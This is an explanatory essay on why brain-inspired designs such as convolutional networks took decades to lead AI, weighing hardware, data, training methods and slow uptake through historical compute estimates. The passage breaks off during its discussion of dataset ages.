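# Why ideas from neuroscience took decades to reach AI: compute and data, or the ideas themselves?

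## What was delayed, and what are the rival explanations?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, rough imitations of nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Training changes those strengths, example by example, until the network's outputs are correct. Researchers took several design ideas for these networks from the brain, and some took decades to produce strong results. The standard example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors at every position in an image. It grew out of recordings from the brains of cats around 1960, but it became the leading method for recognising objects in photographs only after 2012, when a convolutional network now called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

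An idea's lag is the time between its publication and its use in leading AI systems. People who lived through the decades-long lag of ideas from neuroscience disagree about its cause. Some blame slow computers and small collections of labelled images. Others point to undiscovered engineering methods, above all ways to train networks with many layers. Others think the necessary ideas were in print for years and most of the field ignored them. The answer matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. If hardware determines when an idea from neuroscience becomes useful, a discovery today might change little until suitable machines exist.

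### Simple and complex cells

In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes signals from the eyes. They showed the cats small round spots, since cells earlier in the visual pathway respond well to spots, but the cortical cells stayed silent. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that when they slid a black dot into their instrument, hours into recording from one cell, "the cell went off like a machine gun". They came to see that cells in this region respond to lines and edges at particular angles.

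Hubel and Wiesel published their first findings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959) and a much fuller account in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). The later paper covers 303 cells from forty anaesthetised cats, of which they classed 233 as simple and 70 as complex. A simple cell responds to light in a small patch of the visual field that divides into parallel strips. Light on an excitatory strip raises the cell's firing, and light on the strip beside it suppresses the firing. A bright slit produces the strongest response when it lies exactly along the excitatory strip, and turning it more than five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. A complex cell also needs a line at a certain angle, but the line can fall anywhere within a fairly wide area.

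Hubel and Wiesel then suggested how the brain might build simple cells and, from them, complex cells. Cells in the lateral geniculate body, a relay station between eye and cortex, respond to spots. If a simple cell collects signals from relay cells whose spots lie in a row, it will respond to a line along that row. If a complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that share an angle but differ slightly in position, and any one of them can excite it, it will respond to that line wherever it falls. They also speculated that a higher cell, fed by several complex cells, could respond to a whole shape across a considerable range of positions. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every place it might appear. They had no direct evidence for this wiring, called it tentative and warned readers against taking it literally. Robertson (2009), marking the 50th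 anniversary of their classic 1959 paper, notes that the work led to a Nobel Prize in 1981.

### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the speculation into a working computer model. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that alternates layers of S-cells, which act as simple cells, with layers of C-cells, which act as complex cells.

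Each S-layer contains 24 planes of cells. The cells in a plane have the same pattern of input strengths, applied at different places in the image, so they all respond to the same feature. A C-cell takes its input from a small patch of one plane and responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in the patch does, so the feature can move a little without changing the C-cell's output. The next S-layer responds to arrangements of features. In Fukushima's example, the letter A, cells in the first S-layer detect the peak and the junctions where the crossbar meets the legs, and a cell in the second S-layer responds only when those parts appear in roughly the right places. Each stage tolerates a small displacement, and these tolerances add up, so a single C-cell in the last layer responds to an A anywhere in the image.

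The network learned, in Fukushima's phrase, "without a teacher": he showed it patterns and never supplied the right answers. Only the connections into S-cells could change. When a pattern appeared, the S-cells that watched the same small area competed, and the one with the largest output became a candidate; each plane then kept at most one winner. The winner's connections grew according to the rule

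Δa = q · c · u

where u is the output of the C-cell at the other end of the connection, c is a fixed factor that shrinks with distance from the centre of the cell's patch, and q sets the speed of learning. Every other cell in the plane received the same change. Over many showings, each plane came to specialise in one recurring feature.

Fukushima tested the design on images of 16 by 16 points. He showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each and at random positions. Afterwards each digit excited exactly one C-cell in the last layer, even when he shifted the digit, distorted it or added some noise. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only after careful tuning and skilful presentation, and small deviations spoiled the result. Fukushima suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory to test more. The founding paper therefore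 already reports a hardware shortage, though Fukushima only presumed that a larger network would have coped.

Fukushima's debt to biology was looser than most retellings suggest. He took the alternation of simple and complex layers from Hubel and Wiesel's studies of cats, but acknowledged that their hierarchy did not hold in its original form, since some complex cells take input straight from the lateral geniculate body. He also assumed that identical copies of one detector are kept across the visual field. This copying, now called weight sharing, is the defining property of a convolutional network. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses work this way, and adopted it as a hypothesis with some indirect support from the way nerve connections regrow in fish and amphibians.

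### Backpropagation and the network of 1989

Fukushima's learning rule strengthens whatever features recur in the patterns, whether or not they help to tell one pattern from another. Backpropagation gives the network a signal about its mistakes. The program passes an image forward through the layers and compares the output with the correct label to get an error, E. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first and computes, for each connection strength w, how much E would change if w changed slightly, a quantity that mathematicians write ∂E/∂w. Finally it moves every w a small step in the direction that lowers E:

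w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w

with ε as the size of the step. Several people invented the method independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular. It fits weight sharing easily. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give the recipe: to keep two strengths w₁ and w₂ equal, compute ∂E/∂w₁ and ∂E/∂w₂ separately, add them, and use the sum to change both.

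Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined these ideas in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). They revised the network in a conference paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues). The revised network alternates layers of shared-weight feature detectors with layers that average small patches, and backpropagation trains all of it. LeCun and his colleagues called the arrangement "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and identified the learning method as the notable difference. They cited the 1986 work on backpropagation for weight sharing.

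Their data came from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. They trained the network on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. After thirty passes through this set, which took about three days on a Sun workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All its errors were on handwritten digits. When it could reject the 9% of handwritten digits for which its output was least certain, it misread 1% of the rest.

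The 1989 network was smaller than the neocognitron, so size probably doesn't explain its success. It had 4,635 units and 2,578 independent connection strengths, while Fukushima's published dimensions work out at about 11,300 excitatory cells and as many as 29,000 adjustable strengths, counting each shared set once. The training differed far more than the size. Fukushima showed his network 100 images in the five-digit experiment, while Le Cun and colleagues trained theirs with nearly 300,000 presentations. They had both a better learning method and a machine that could run it for three days on real data, and comparing the two papers can't separate the effects of each.

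By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a journalist's history of the period, cites the journalist Cade Metz as writing that the technology at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. Attempts to apply the same approach to larger and more complex images went badly, and many researchers moved to other methods.

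### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large set of photographs that online workers labelled by hand. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of the program's five guesses is right.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes eight layers of adjustable connections. Five are convolutional, and in the other three every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The network had 60 million adjustable strengths, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The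 design was recognisably that of 1989, with feature detectors, pooling layers and backpropagation throughout. LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable strengths, a thousandth as many as AlexNet.

On Hinton's slide of the 2012 results, Toronto's AlexNet has an error rate of 16.4%. The University of Tokyo follows with 26.1%, Oxford with 26.9%, a joint team from the French institute INRIA and Xerox with 27.0%, and Amsterdam with 29.5%. The four rivals are within three and a half points of one another, and AlexNet's error rate is almost ten points lower than the best of theirs.

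Other accounts give different figures for the same success because the team submitted more than one version. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered it to 16.4%. The official winning figure of 15.3% came from seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger ImageNet release of about 15 million pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues put the runner-up at 26.2%, and the 0.1-point difference from Hinton's slide is probably due to rounding. The 17.0% in the reprint's abstract is for the test images of the 2010 contest, for which the abstract on the conference's page for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives 18.9%. The 16.4% is the fairest figure to compare with the 2012 rivals, since those five networks learned only from the contest's own images.

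### Three different waits

From the full account of simple and complex cells to AlexNet is fifty years, and those years contain three separate waits.

| Wait | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology to model | Hubel and Wiesel, 1962 | Neocognitron, 1980 | 18 years |
| Model to trainable network | Neocognitron, 1980 | LeCun's digit network, 1989 | 9 years |
| Trainable network to dominance | LeCun's digit network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years |

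Only the delay between the biological discovery and a working model was a delay in applying neuroscience, and researchers were trying to apply it during that time. Fukushima lists four earlier attempts to build pattern recognisers modelled on the brain, from 1962, 1966, 1971 and 1975, the last of them his own. Most failed badly when the pattern moved or changed shape. After 1980 the biological idea existed as a published, working program, and the 1989 network needed no further discoveries about cat vision. AlexNet did borrow one more idea from biology, a step that makes neighbouring detectors damp each other's activity, as real neurons do. That step lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, a small part of AlexNet's lead.

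So the 23 years before AlexNet, the longest wait and the one people usually mean by the delay, provide little direct evidence of how long AI takes to absorb neuroscience. They are the time a known engineering design took to beat its competitors on hard images. The wait was shorter for reading digits, where the convolutional network was in commercial use within about a decade of the 1989 papers.

### Three explanations and their tests

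The readiness explanation attributes the lag to computing power and data, which did not exist yet or cost too much. Hooker (2020) argues in "The Lost Decades", a section of *The Hardware Lottery*, that most of the algorithmic parts were in place by 1989 and that hardware was largely to blame for the gap before deep networks won acceptance. An ordinary processor works through its instructions more or less in sequence and fetches its data through one narrow channel, whereas a neural network consists mostly of huge batches of multiplications that could run in parallel. According to the Understanding AI history, LeCun lacked the chips to train a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, and even with a big enough supercomputer he would have lacked the images.

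To test this explanation, we can imagine that researchers in 1990 had the chips and photographs of 2012 but kept their own training methods. The explanation holds if a scaled-up digit network would then have beaten its rivals. If the network would have stalled, something besides chips and data was missing.

The missing-methods explanation attributes the delay to engineering ideas that nobody had found. One way to test it is to ask what researchers in 1990 could have done with every training method known in 2012, but only their own workstations and their few thousand images. Krizhevsky and colleagues supply some evidence that methods mattered. Without dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, their network overfitted substantially, meaning that it fitted its training images far better than new ones. They also wrote that they could not have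 experimented with such large networks using the older type of unit. That second point shows how hard the explanations are to separate, since a method that makes training several times faster has the same effect as a machine that is several times faster.

The slow-uptake explanation is that the ideas were in print, but people did not know them, did not believe them or would not fund them. Plenty of anecdotes support this, including the rejection of a paper by LeCun's group at the leading computer-vision conference because it used neural networks. The test is whether, in a given year before 2012, a convinced, well-funded group could have assembled the 2012 result from what was then on sale. If it could have done so in 2008 but not in 1998, disbelief delayed the result by between four and fourteen years. Scepticism caused no direct delay in years when nobody could have built it anyway.

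All of these tests look for the binding constraint, the one input whose earlier arrival would have brought the result forward. Suppose that a result needs n inputs, that each is indispensable, and that they become available at dates t₁ to tₙ. The result can then come no earlier than

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

and only the last input to arrive is binding. Bringing it forward helps only until the next-to-last becomes the obstacle. Take three of AlexNet's ingredients. Nvidia announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to other kinds of calculation, in 2006. ImageNet came out in 2009 and dropout in 2012. If all three were indispensable, dropout was the binding constraint, and its invention in 1990 would have gained three years at most. ImageNet in 1990 would have gained nothing.

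Real inputs can substitute for one another. More images can make up for the lack of dropout, for example, so "indispensable" is usually too strong. Inputs also depend on one another. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, has recalled that before it "people did not believe in data". A dataset may be missing because it was impossible to build or because hardly anyone thought it worth building. In the second case, slow uptake causes what looks like a lack of readiness.

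The historical record is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Hooker borrows the opening of *Anna Karenina* to explain that success needs many things to go right at once, so one deficiency is enough for failure. The disappointments of the 1990s could therefore have come from a shortage of any single input, or of all of them. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

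"Insight" can mean two things here. Neuroscience insight is knowledge of how brains work, such as the finding that some visual cells are much more sensitive to position than others. Engineering insight is knowledge of how to make an artificial network learn, such as backpropagation or dropout. People often say that the idea was right all along and lacked only computers, data and a few training tricks, which groups the tricks with hardware even though they are ideas. Evidence that training methods held AlexNet back would show that ideas can be the bottleneck, but not that more knowledge of the brain would have helped.

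### Hinton's four reasons

The best-known diagnosis, from Hinton, combines a lack of data and compute with problems in the ideas themselves. On a 2015 slide, he asked what was actually wrong with backpropagation in 1986 and began his answer, "We all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed." He then gave four reasons: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the starting values of the connections "in a stupid way", and they used the wrong type of non-linearity, the function that turns a unit's total input into its output.

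Data and computers belong to the readiness explanation, while starting values and the choice of function belong to the missing methods explanation. Slow uptake is not on the list, but it is implicit in the opening remark, since people who draw the wrong conclusion from a failure tend to stop trying. Nothing on the list is a fact about the brain that researchers lacked in 1986.

The weight Hinton gives each item has changed over time. In a 2012 online course, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. Three years later, he said computers had been millions of times too slow, and he gave a larger figure for datasets too. The difference may be partly because the course explained why researchers gave up on backpropagation in the 1990s, while the 2015 slide was about 1986. In a 2017 prologue, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever blamed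 only a lack of data and computation, and no longer listed the starting values or the non-linearity as causes. In the epilogue, they credited ImageNet with supplying the "essential missing ingredient".

These are the recollections of a participant whose side won, and none of the figures is a measurement. The figure for data can be roughly checked. The ImageNet contest had 1.2 million training images, about 120 times the 9,840 that LeCun's group used in 1989. That is closer to "hundreds" than to "thousands", but classifying digits and classifying photographs are such different tasks that the ratio proves little. The figure for computers is harder to check, because it depends on whether one compares a 1986 workstation with a 2012 graphics card or compares the largest machines of each year.

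## Could AlexNet have been trained earlier?

Hinton gave two figures for how much too slow the computers were, thousands of times and millions of times. To check them, we need to know how much arithmetic AlexNet's training required and how fast earlier machines could do it. Engineers count arithmetic in FLOP, each a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second.

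### The cost of the 2012 run

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of the computation behind well-known AI results, works out AlexNet's cost in two ways. One is to count operations. Passing a single image forward through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, so 1.5 billion FLOP. Working backwards to find the corrections costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to 4.5 billion FLOP per image. The network went through its 1.2 million training images about 90 times:

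1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 4.5 × 10⁹ FLOP ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's own total is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, a difference of rounding. The other way starts from the hardware. Each of the two GTX 580 cards had a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, and the run took five to six days, or about 475,000 seconds. Real programs never reach peak speed, and OpenAI assumed that this one reached a third of it:

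2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The one-third is a guess from experience, but the operation count doesn't depend on it, and the two estimates agree closely. Dividing the total by the running time gives the cards' actual combined speed, about 1 trillion FLOP per second. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, so 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is a rough figure.

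The total computation also depended on the training methods. Krizhevsky and colleagues estimated that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Their faster-learning units reduced the number, and a group using the same design with the units of 1990 would probably have needed several times more computation.

### Workstations and supercomputers

LeCun's group trained its revised digit network in three days on a Sun workstation, which is a convenient benchmark for late-1980s computing. The network had about 98,000 connections, counting each use of a shared connection separately. Each connection takes about six FLOP per image: a multiplication and an addition for the forward pass, and twice that for the backward pass. Nearly 300,000 presentations then add up to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or roughly 0.7 million FLOP per second over three days. AlexNet needed about three million times as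 much arithmetic, so training it on the same Sun would have taken some 24,000 years.

The two graphics cards of 2012 were therefore about 1.5 million times faster than a good workstation of 1989, close to Hinton's larger figure. Supercomputers of the time were far faster than the Sun workstation. The Cray Y-MP, which went on sale in 1988, had a peak speed of about 2.7 billion FLOP per second with all eight processors working. Training AlexNet on it would have taken six years at peak speed and sixty years at a tenth of that speed. The 2012 cards were about 400 times faster than the Cray at its peak and 4,000 times faster than the Cray at a tenth of its peak, so "thousands" is also a reasonable description for a comparison with a supercomputer.

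Computers that could have trained AlexNet in a reasonable time arrived around 1997. ASCI Red, built by Intel for Sandia National Laboratories, was the first computer to pass 1 trillion FLOP per second on the standard speed test. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 5 × 10⁵ seconds, or five to six days, the same as on Krizhevsky's graphics cards.

ASCI Red would almost certainly have been slower in practice, because thousands of processors had to share the work. Krizhevsky's team updated the network after every 128 images, which comes to about 840,000 updates over 90 passes. To finish in under six days, the machine would have had about 0.6 seconds for each update. In that time its processors would have had to do the arithmetic and exchange corrections for 60 million connection strengths, or 240 megabytes at four bytes each. At a tenth of full speed, each update would have taken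 about six seconds and the whole run about two months. OpenAI usually assumed that ordinary processors reach 17% of their peak, so a tenth is a cautious assumption for a machine with thousands of them.

A run like AlexNet's was therefore physically possible by about 1997, but no university vision group could have paid for it. The US government spent tens of millions of dollars on ASCI Red, chiefly to simulate nuclear weapons. Krizhevsky used two consumer gaming cards that together cost around a thousand dollars.

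### What a bigger budget could have bought

Anyone with enough money could have closed the gap between the Sun and the Cray by buying the Cray. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued more generally that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from around 1960 to 1990, even though computers improved enormously. Researchers went from sharing one very expensive machine to each having a cheap one, but their programs ran no faster. Computing power per program began to rise only in the 1990s.

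The Sun's 0.7 million FLOP per second fits Moravec's plateau well, though an instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same. If he was right, the slow machine on a researcher's desk in 1989 reflected what people were willing to spend on one experiment as well as what engineers could build. That willingness depended on what people believed about neural networks. A generous sponsor could have paid for a Cray, which in 1988 had a peak speed about 4,000 times the Sun's. But the cards of 2012 were another 400 times faster, and nobody in 1988 knew how to build such a machine. Even with unlimited money, training AlexNet in 1988 would have taken six years.

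OpenAI's later addendum to its analysis is hard to reconcile with Moravec's plateau. OpenAI looked at AI systems that learn from data, starting with the perceptron of 1959, and found that the computation used for notable results doubled about every two years until 2012. At that rate, computation grows more than 30,000-fold in thirty years. OpenAI also found that the field's booms and busts had little effect on the trend, which is evidence against the idea that funding cuts deprived learning systems of computing power.

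However, the two claims are about different quantities. Moravec described the speed of the computers that ran ordinary AI programs, most of which did not learn. OpenAI estimated the total computation used in a training run, which also grows when the run lasts longer. It also chose prominent results, whose makers may have had better machines than their colleagues, and aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older figures. Moravec's plateau is probably fairly accurate for the typical researcher but not for the most ambitious experiments.

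### Graphics cards before AlexNet

Graphics cards let small groups afford more computation, and researchers were trying neural networks on them eight years before AlexNet. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, ran a small text-detection network on a graphics card. They combined many input patches into one large matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do well. The job took 11.7 seconds on an ordinary processor and about half a second on the card, a 20-fold gain. However, they used the card only to run the network after it had been trained.

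Training was harder. In 2005, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits using two consumer cards. They had to express every step of backpropagation as an instruction for colouring the pixels of a triangle, because the cards could do nothing else. ATI's card ran up to seven times faster than an ordinary processor, but it stored numbers with only 24 bits. Rounding lost the tiny corrections made during training, and the trained network made about twice as many errors as one trained on the processor. Nvidia's card used 32 bits and matched the processor's accuracy, but it was at most 3.3 times faster. Intel's mathematics library made the same processor 2.2 times faster without a graphics card.

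The largest network that Steinkraus and colleagues tested had 784 inputs, 1,000 units in the middle layer and 10 outputs, which makes 794,000 connections and about 4.8 million FLOP per digit. The ordinary processor handled 89 digits a second, and the mid-2000s Nvidia card was 3.3 times as fast, so the card achieved about 1.4 billion FLOP per second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about eleven years. Steinkraus and colleagues thought they were getting much less out of the cards than the manufacturers advertised, because neither company had published the details they needed, so a better program might have cut this time substantially.

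High-end cards cost $200 to $500 then. In theory, 24 of them would have cut the training time from eleven years to under six months for at most $12,000, which a university group could have afforded. But the cards had no good way to work together, because data travelled quickly from the computer to a card but very slowly back. Even in 2012, when GTX 580s could read and write each other's memory directly, Krizhevsky and colleagues let the two halves of their network communicate only at certain layers. According to OpenAI, equipment for training on many cards at once was still uncommon between 2012 and 2014.

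Convolutional networks followed in 2006, when Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues published *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They rewrote each convolutional layer as a single matrix multiplication. With that change and a standard library, the networks ran 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor and 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a graphics card. The card's advantage over well-written code on an ordinary processor was still small.

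After Nvidia announced CUDA the same year, programmers no longer had to write their calculations as graphics operations. By 2010 Scherer, Schulz and Behnke had used it to train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster than an ordinary processor could (*Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*). If a card was a hundred times faster than the 2005 processor running basic code, it would have done about 42 billion FLOP per second, and AlexNet would have taken four and a half months on one card or a little over two months on two. Processors had improved by 2010, so the true time was probably shorter.

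A single training run of AlexNet's size became affordable on an academic budget between 2006 and 2010. The best guess is around 2009, when, according to Understanding AI, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech.

An organisation with enough money could get the same result without graphics cards by using many more ordinary processors. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment, which used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, with a paper published a year later that solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards. The later experiment seems to have run on several machines, so her count may be low, but even a dozen cards would be far less hardware. Google's method could have worked earlier, too. On the 2005 figures, about a thousand ordinary processors running Intel's library would have matched the combined speed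 of Krizhevsky's two cards if the work had divided perfectly among them. At a tenth of that efficiency, they would have finished AlexNet in two months. A large technology company could have afforded such a cluster in 2005, but a typical university department couldn't.

### Memory and failed runs

Memory was a limit as well as speed. AlexNet's 60 million connection strengths take 240 megabytes, and training keeps two more numbers for each one, its latest correction and a running total of past corrections, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. Storing the outputs of the network's 650,000 units for 128 images takes about another 330 megabytes. A program therefore needs at least a gigabyte, and Krizhevsky's needed more, so his team split the network across two cards with three gigabytes each. Workstations of the late 1980s usually had tens of megabytes at most.

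Storing the photographs would also have been a problem. Krizhevsky's team shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 1.2 million images take up about 236 gigabytes uncompressed. In the late 1980s, that would have required about 236 disks of one gigabyte each, a generous size for the time.

A researcher also needs many runs to get the design right. Krizhevsky and colleagues tested versions of the network with any one convolutional layer removed, without the step that makes neighbouring detectors damp each other, with different pooling, and with half as many detectors. Their contest entries, which averaged several networks, needed further runs. If the whole project took the equivalent of twenty full runs, which is probably a low guess, it would have taken less than four months on two GTX 580s, more than three years of exclusive use of ASCI Red at a tenth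 of its speed, and over a century on the Cray. Slow runs also delay learning from mistakes, because someone who waits two months for each result can act on only six results a year.

A weapons laboratory that bought the right computer in 1997 and devoted it to learning from photographs might have had a network like AlexNet by about 2000. For a university group, the project probably became practical only around 2010, when graphics cards like the GTX 580 went on sale. A lack of computing power alone can therefore explain nearly all of the delay between 1989 and the late 2000s, provided that the methods stayed the same, but only a year or two of the delay after that.

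### Converting better methods into years

Better methods would have reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how far this compute fell after 2012. They set the target at 79.1%, the top-5 accuracy of their own copy of AlexNet. For sixteen networks published up to 2019, they calculated the training compute by multiplying the FLOP needed per image, the number of images in one pass through the training set, and the number of passes needed to reach the target.

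In 2012, AlexNet was the network that needed the least computation to reach its level of accuracy, with 90 passes through the training data. GoogLeNet, from 2014, matched that accuracy with 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation, so the total fell by a factor of 4.3. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes and half the arithmetic per image, which made its total 44 times smaller than AlexNet's. Some famous networks needed more computation than AlexNet. VGG-11 took about 1.4 times as much to match AlexNet's accuracy, though it ended up more accurate.

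A factor like this is a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times less computation a new method needs to match an old method's result. It converts into years of hardware progress through the doubling time D of computing speed at a given price:

years = D × log₂(gain)

A 44-fold gain equals about 5.5 doublings, which would take 8 to 11 years at a doubling time D of 18 months to two years.

| Machine | Speed in FLOP per second | AlexNet as trained in 2012 | Same accuracy with 2019 methods |
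|---|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | 0.7 million, achieved | 24,000 years | over 500 years |
| Cray Y-MP, 1988 | 2.7 billion, peak | 6 years | 7 weeks |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 100 billion, a tenth of full speed | 2 months | 1.3 days |
| Nvidia card, 2005 | 1.4 billion, achieved | 11 years | 3 months |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 1 trillion, achieved | 5 to 6 days | 3 hours |

With the methods of 2019, a Cray in 1988 could have trained a network as good as AlexNet in about two months, or in sixteen months if it ran at a tenth of its peak speed. A single card from 2005 would have taken three months. Better methods could also have eased the shortage of memory. The SqueezeNet paper claimed AlexNet's accuracy with 50 times fewer connection strengths. SqueezeNet was also one of the sixteen networks Hernandez and Brown measured, and they found that it needed less than a third of AlexNet's computation.

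The number of years that better ideas save depends on how fast computing power is growing. The Nvidia card of 2005 achieved 1.4 billion FLOP per second on a neural network, and each of Krizhevsky's cards achieved about 500 billion. Chips and software improved together, so speed rose more than 350-fold in seven years, doubling every ten months. At that pace, a 44-fold gain saves only about four and a half years. This fits the dates above, since the methods of 2019 would have brought one affordable run forward from about 2009 to 2005. During Moravec's plateau, when the computing power behind a typical program hardly grew, the same gain would have saved the typical researcher decades. The figure of 8 to 11 years is an average that assumes steady hardware progress, which the field did not have.

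The 44-fold figure is uncertain. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and had Krizhevsky stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, or about 7 to 10 years. But Hernandez and Brown believe their method understates progress, because they didn't tune the later networks to reach AlexNet's level quickly and started counting only in 2012. AlexNet itself was an advance in method, and matching it by enlarging older systems would have taken far more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They suggest that a breakthrough that makes a task possible at all can be worth a factor of 100 or more, though they did not measure this.

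There is less evidence for the decades before 2012. Hernandez and Brown cite Katja Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields. In those fields, better methods contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as faster hardware. Grace advised readers to treat her estimates as optimistic, because people tend to measure the problems that are going well.

Fewer operations do not always mean less time. Many of the savings come from sparse designs, which leave out most of the possible connections. Chips built for dense multiplication run those designs less efficiently, so a Cray might not have achieved the full 44-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also counted only the final training run and left out the search that trained and compared many candidates to find part of EfficientNet's design. Nobody could have run that search in 1988, so the later methods depended partly on later machines.

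Gains can also depend on the size of the experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If image networks behave similarly, a group in 1990 that trained much smaller networks for easier tasks would have gained less than 44-fold from the same ideas. Hernandez and Brown found a similar rate of progress at higher accuracy, a 10-fold gain in about four years, but both of their targets lie far beyond what anyone could have trained in 1990.

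All of their comparisons also used the full ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, but it still needed them, so the 8 to 11 years apply only to someone who already had ImageNet.

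## Were large labelled datasets the missing input?

ImageNet came out only in 2009, so a group with better chips or training methods in the 1990s would still have had no comparable set of photographs to learn from. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested more generally that a shortage of good training data, more than a shortage of algorithms, might have set the dates of AI's major breakthroughs. As evidence, he worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of each of six breakthroughs.

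| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching ahead through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion words and word pieces from web and news pages | 0 |
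| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, which combines several models | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sources | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet contest images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, which learns from rewards | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 Atari games | 2 |
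| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

The algorithms were nearly seven times as old as the datasets, though Wissner-Gross rounded the ratio to six. He concluded that the published algorithms behind breakthroughs often go unused until somebody builds a large, high-quality dataset, and that putting datasets first might speed up breakthroughs tenfold. Fei-Fei Li and her former student Jia Deng, who built ImageNet, quoted his opening claim in *Where have we been?*, their 2017 talk for the final year of the ImageNet contest.

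### Problems with the comparison

If every input is necessary, progress has to wait for the last one to arrive, so looking for the newest input is a sensible way to find what caused the delay. The method needs a complete list of inputs, though, and Wissner-Gross compared only two.

Datasets would also look new even if they had no effect on when breakthroughs happened. If a field gets an important new dataset every L years, researchers always use the latest one, and breakthroughs come at random moments, then the latest dataset will be L/2 years old on average when a breakthrough comes. If L is a little over five years, that average is 2.7 years, which matches the table.

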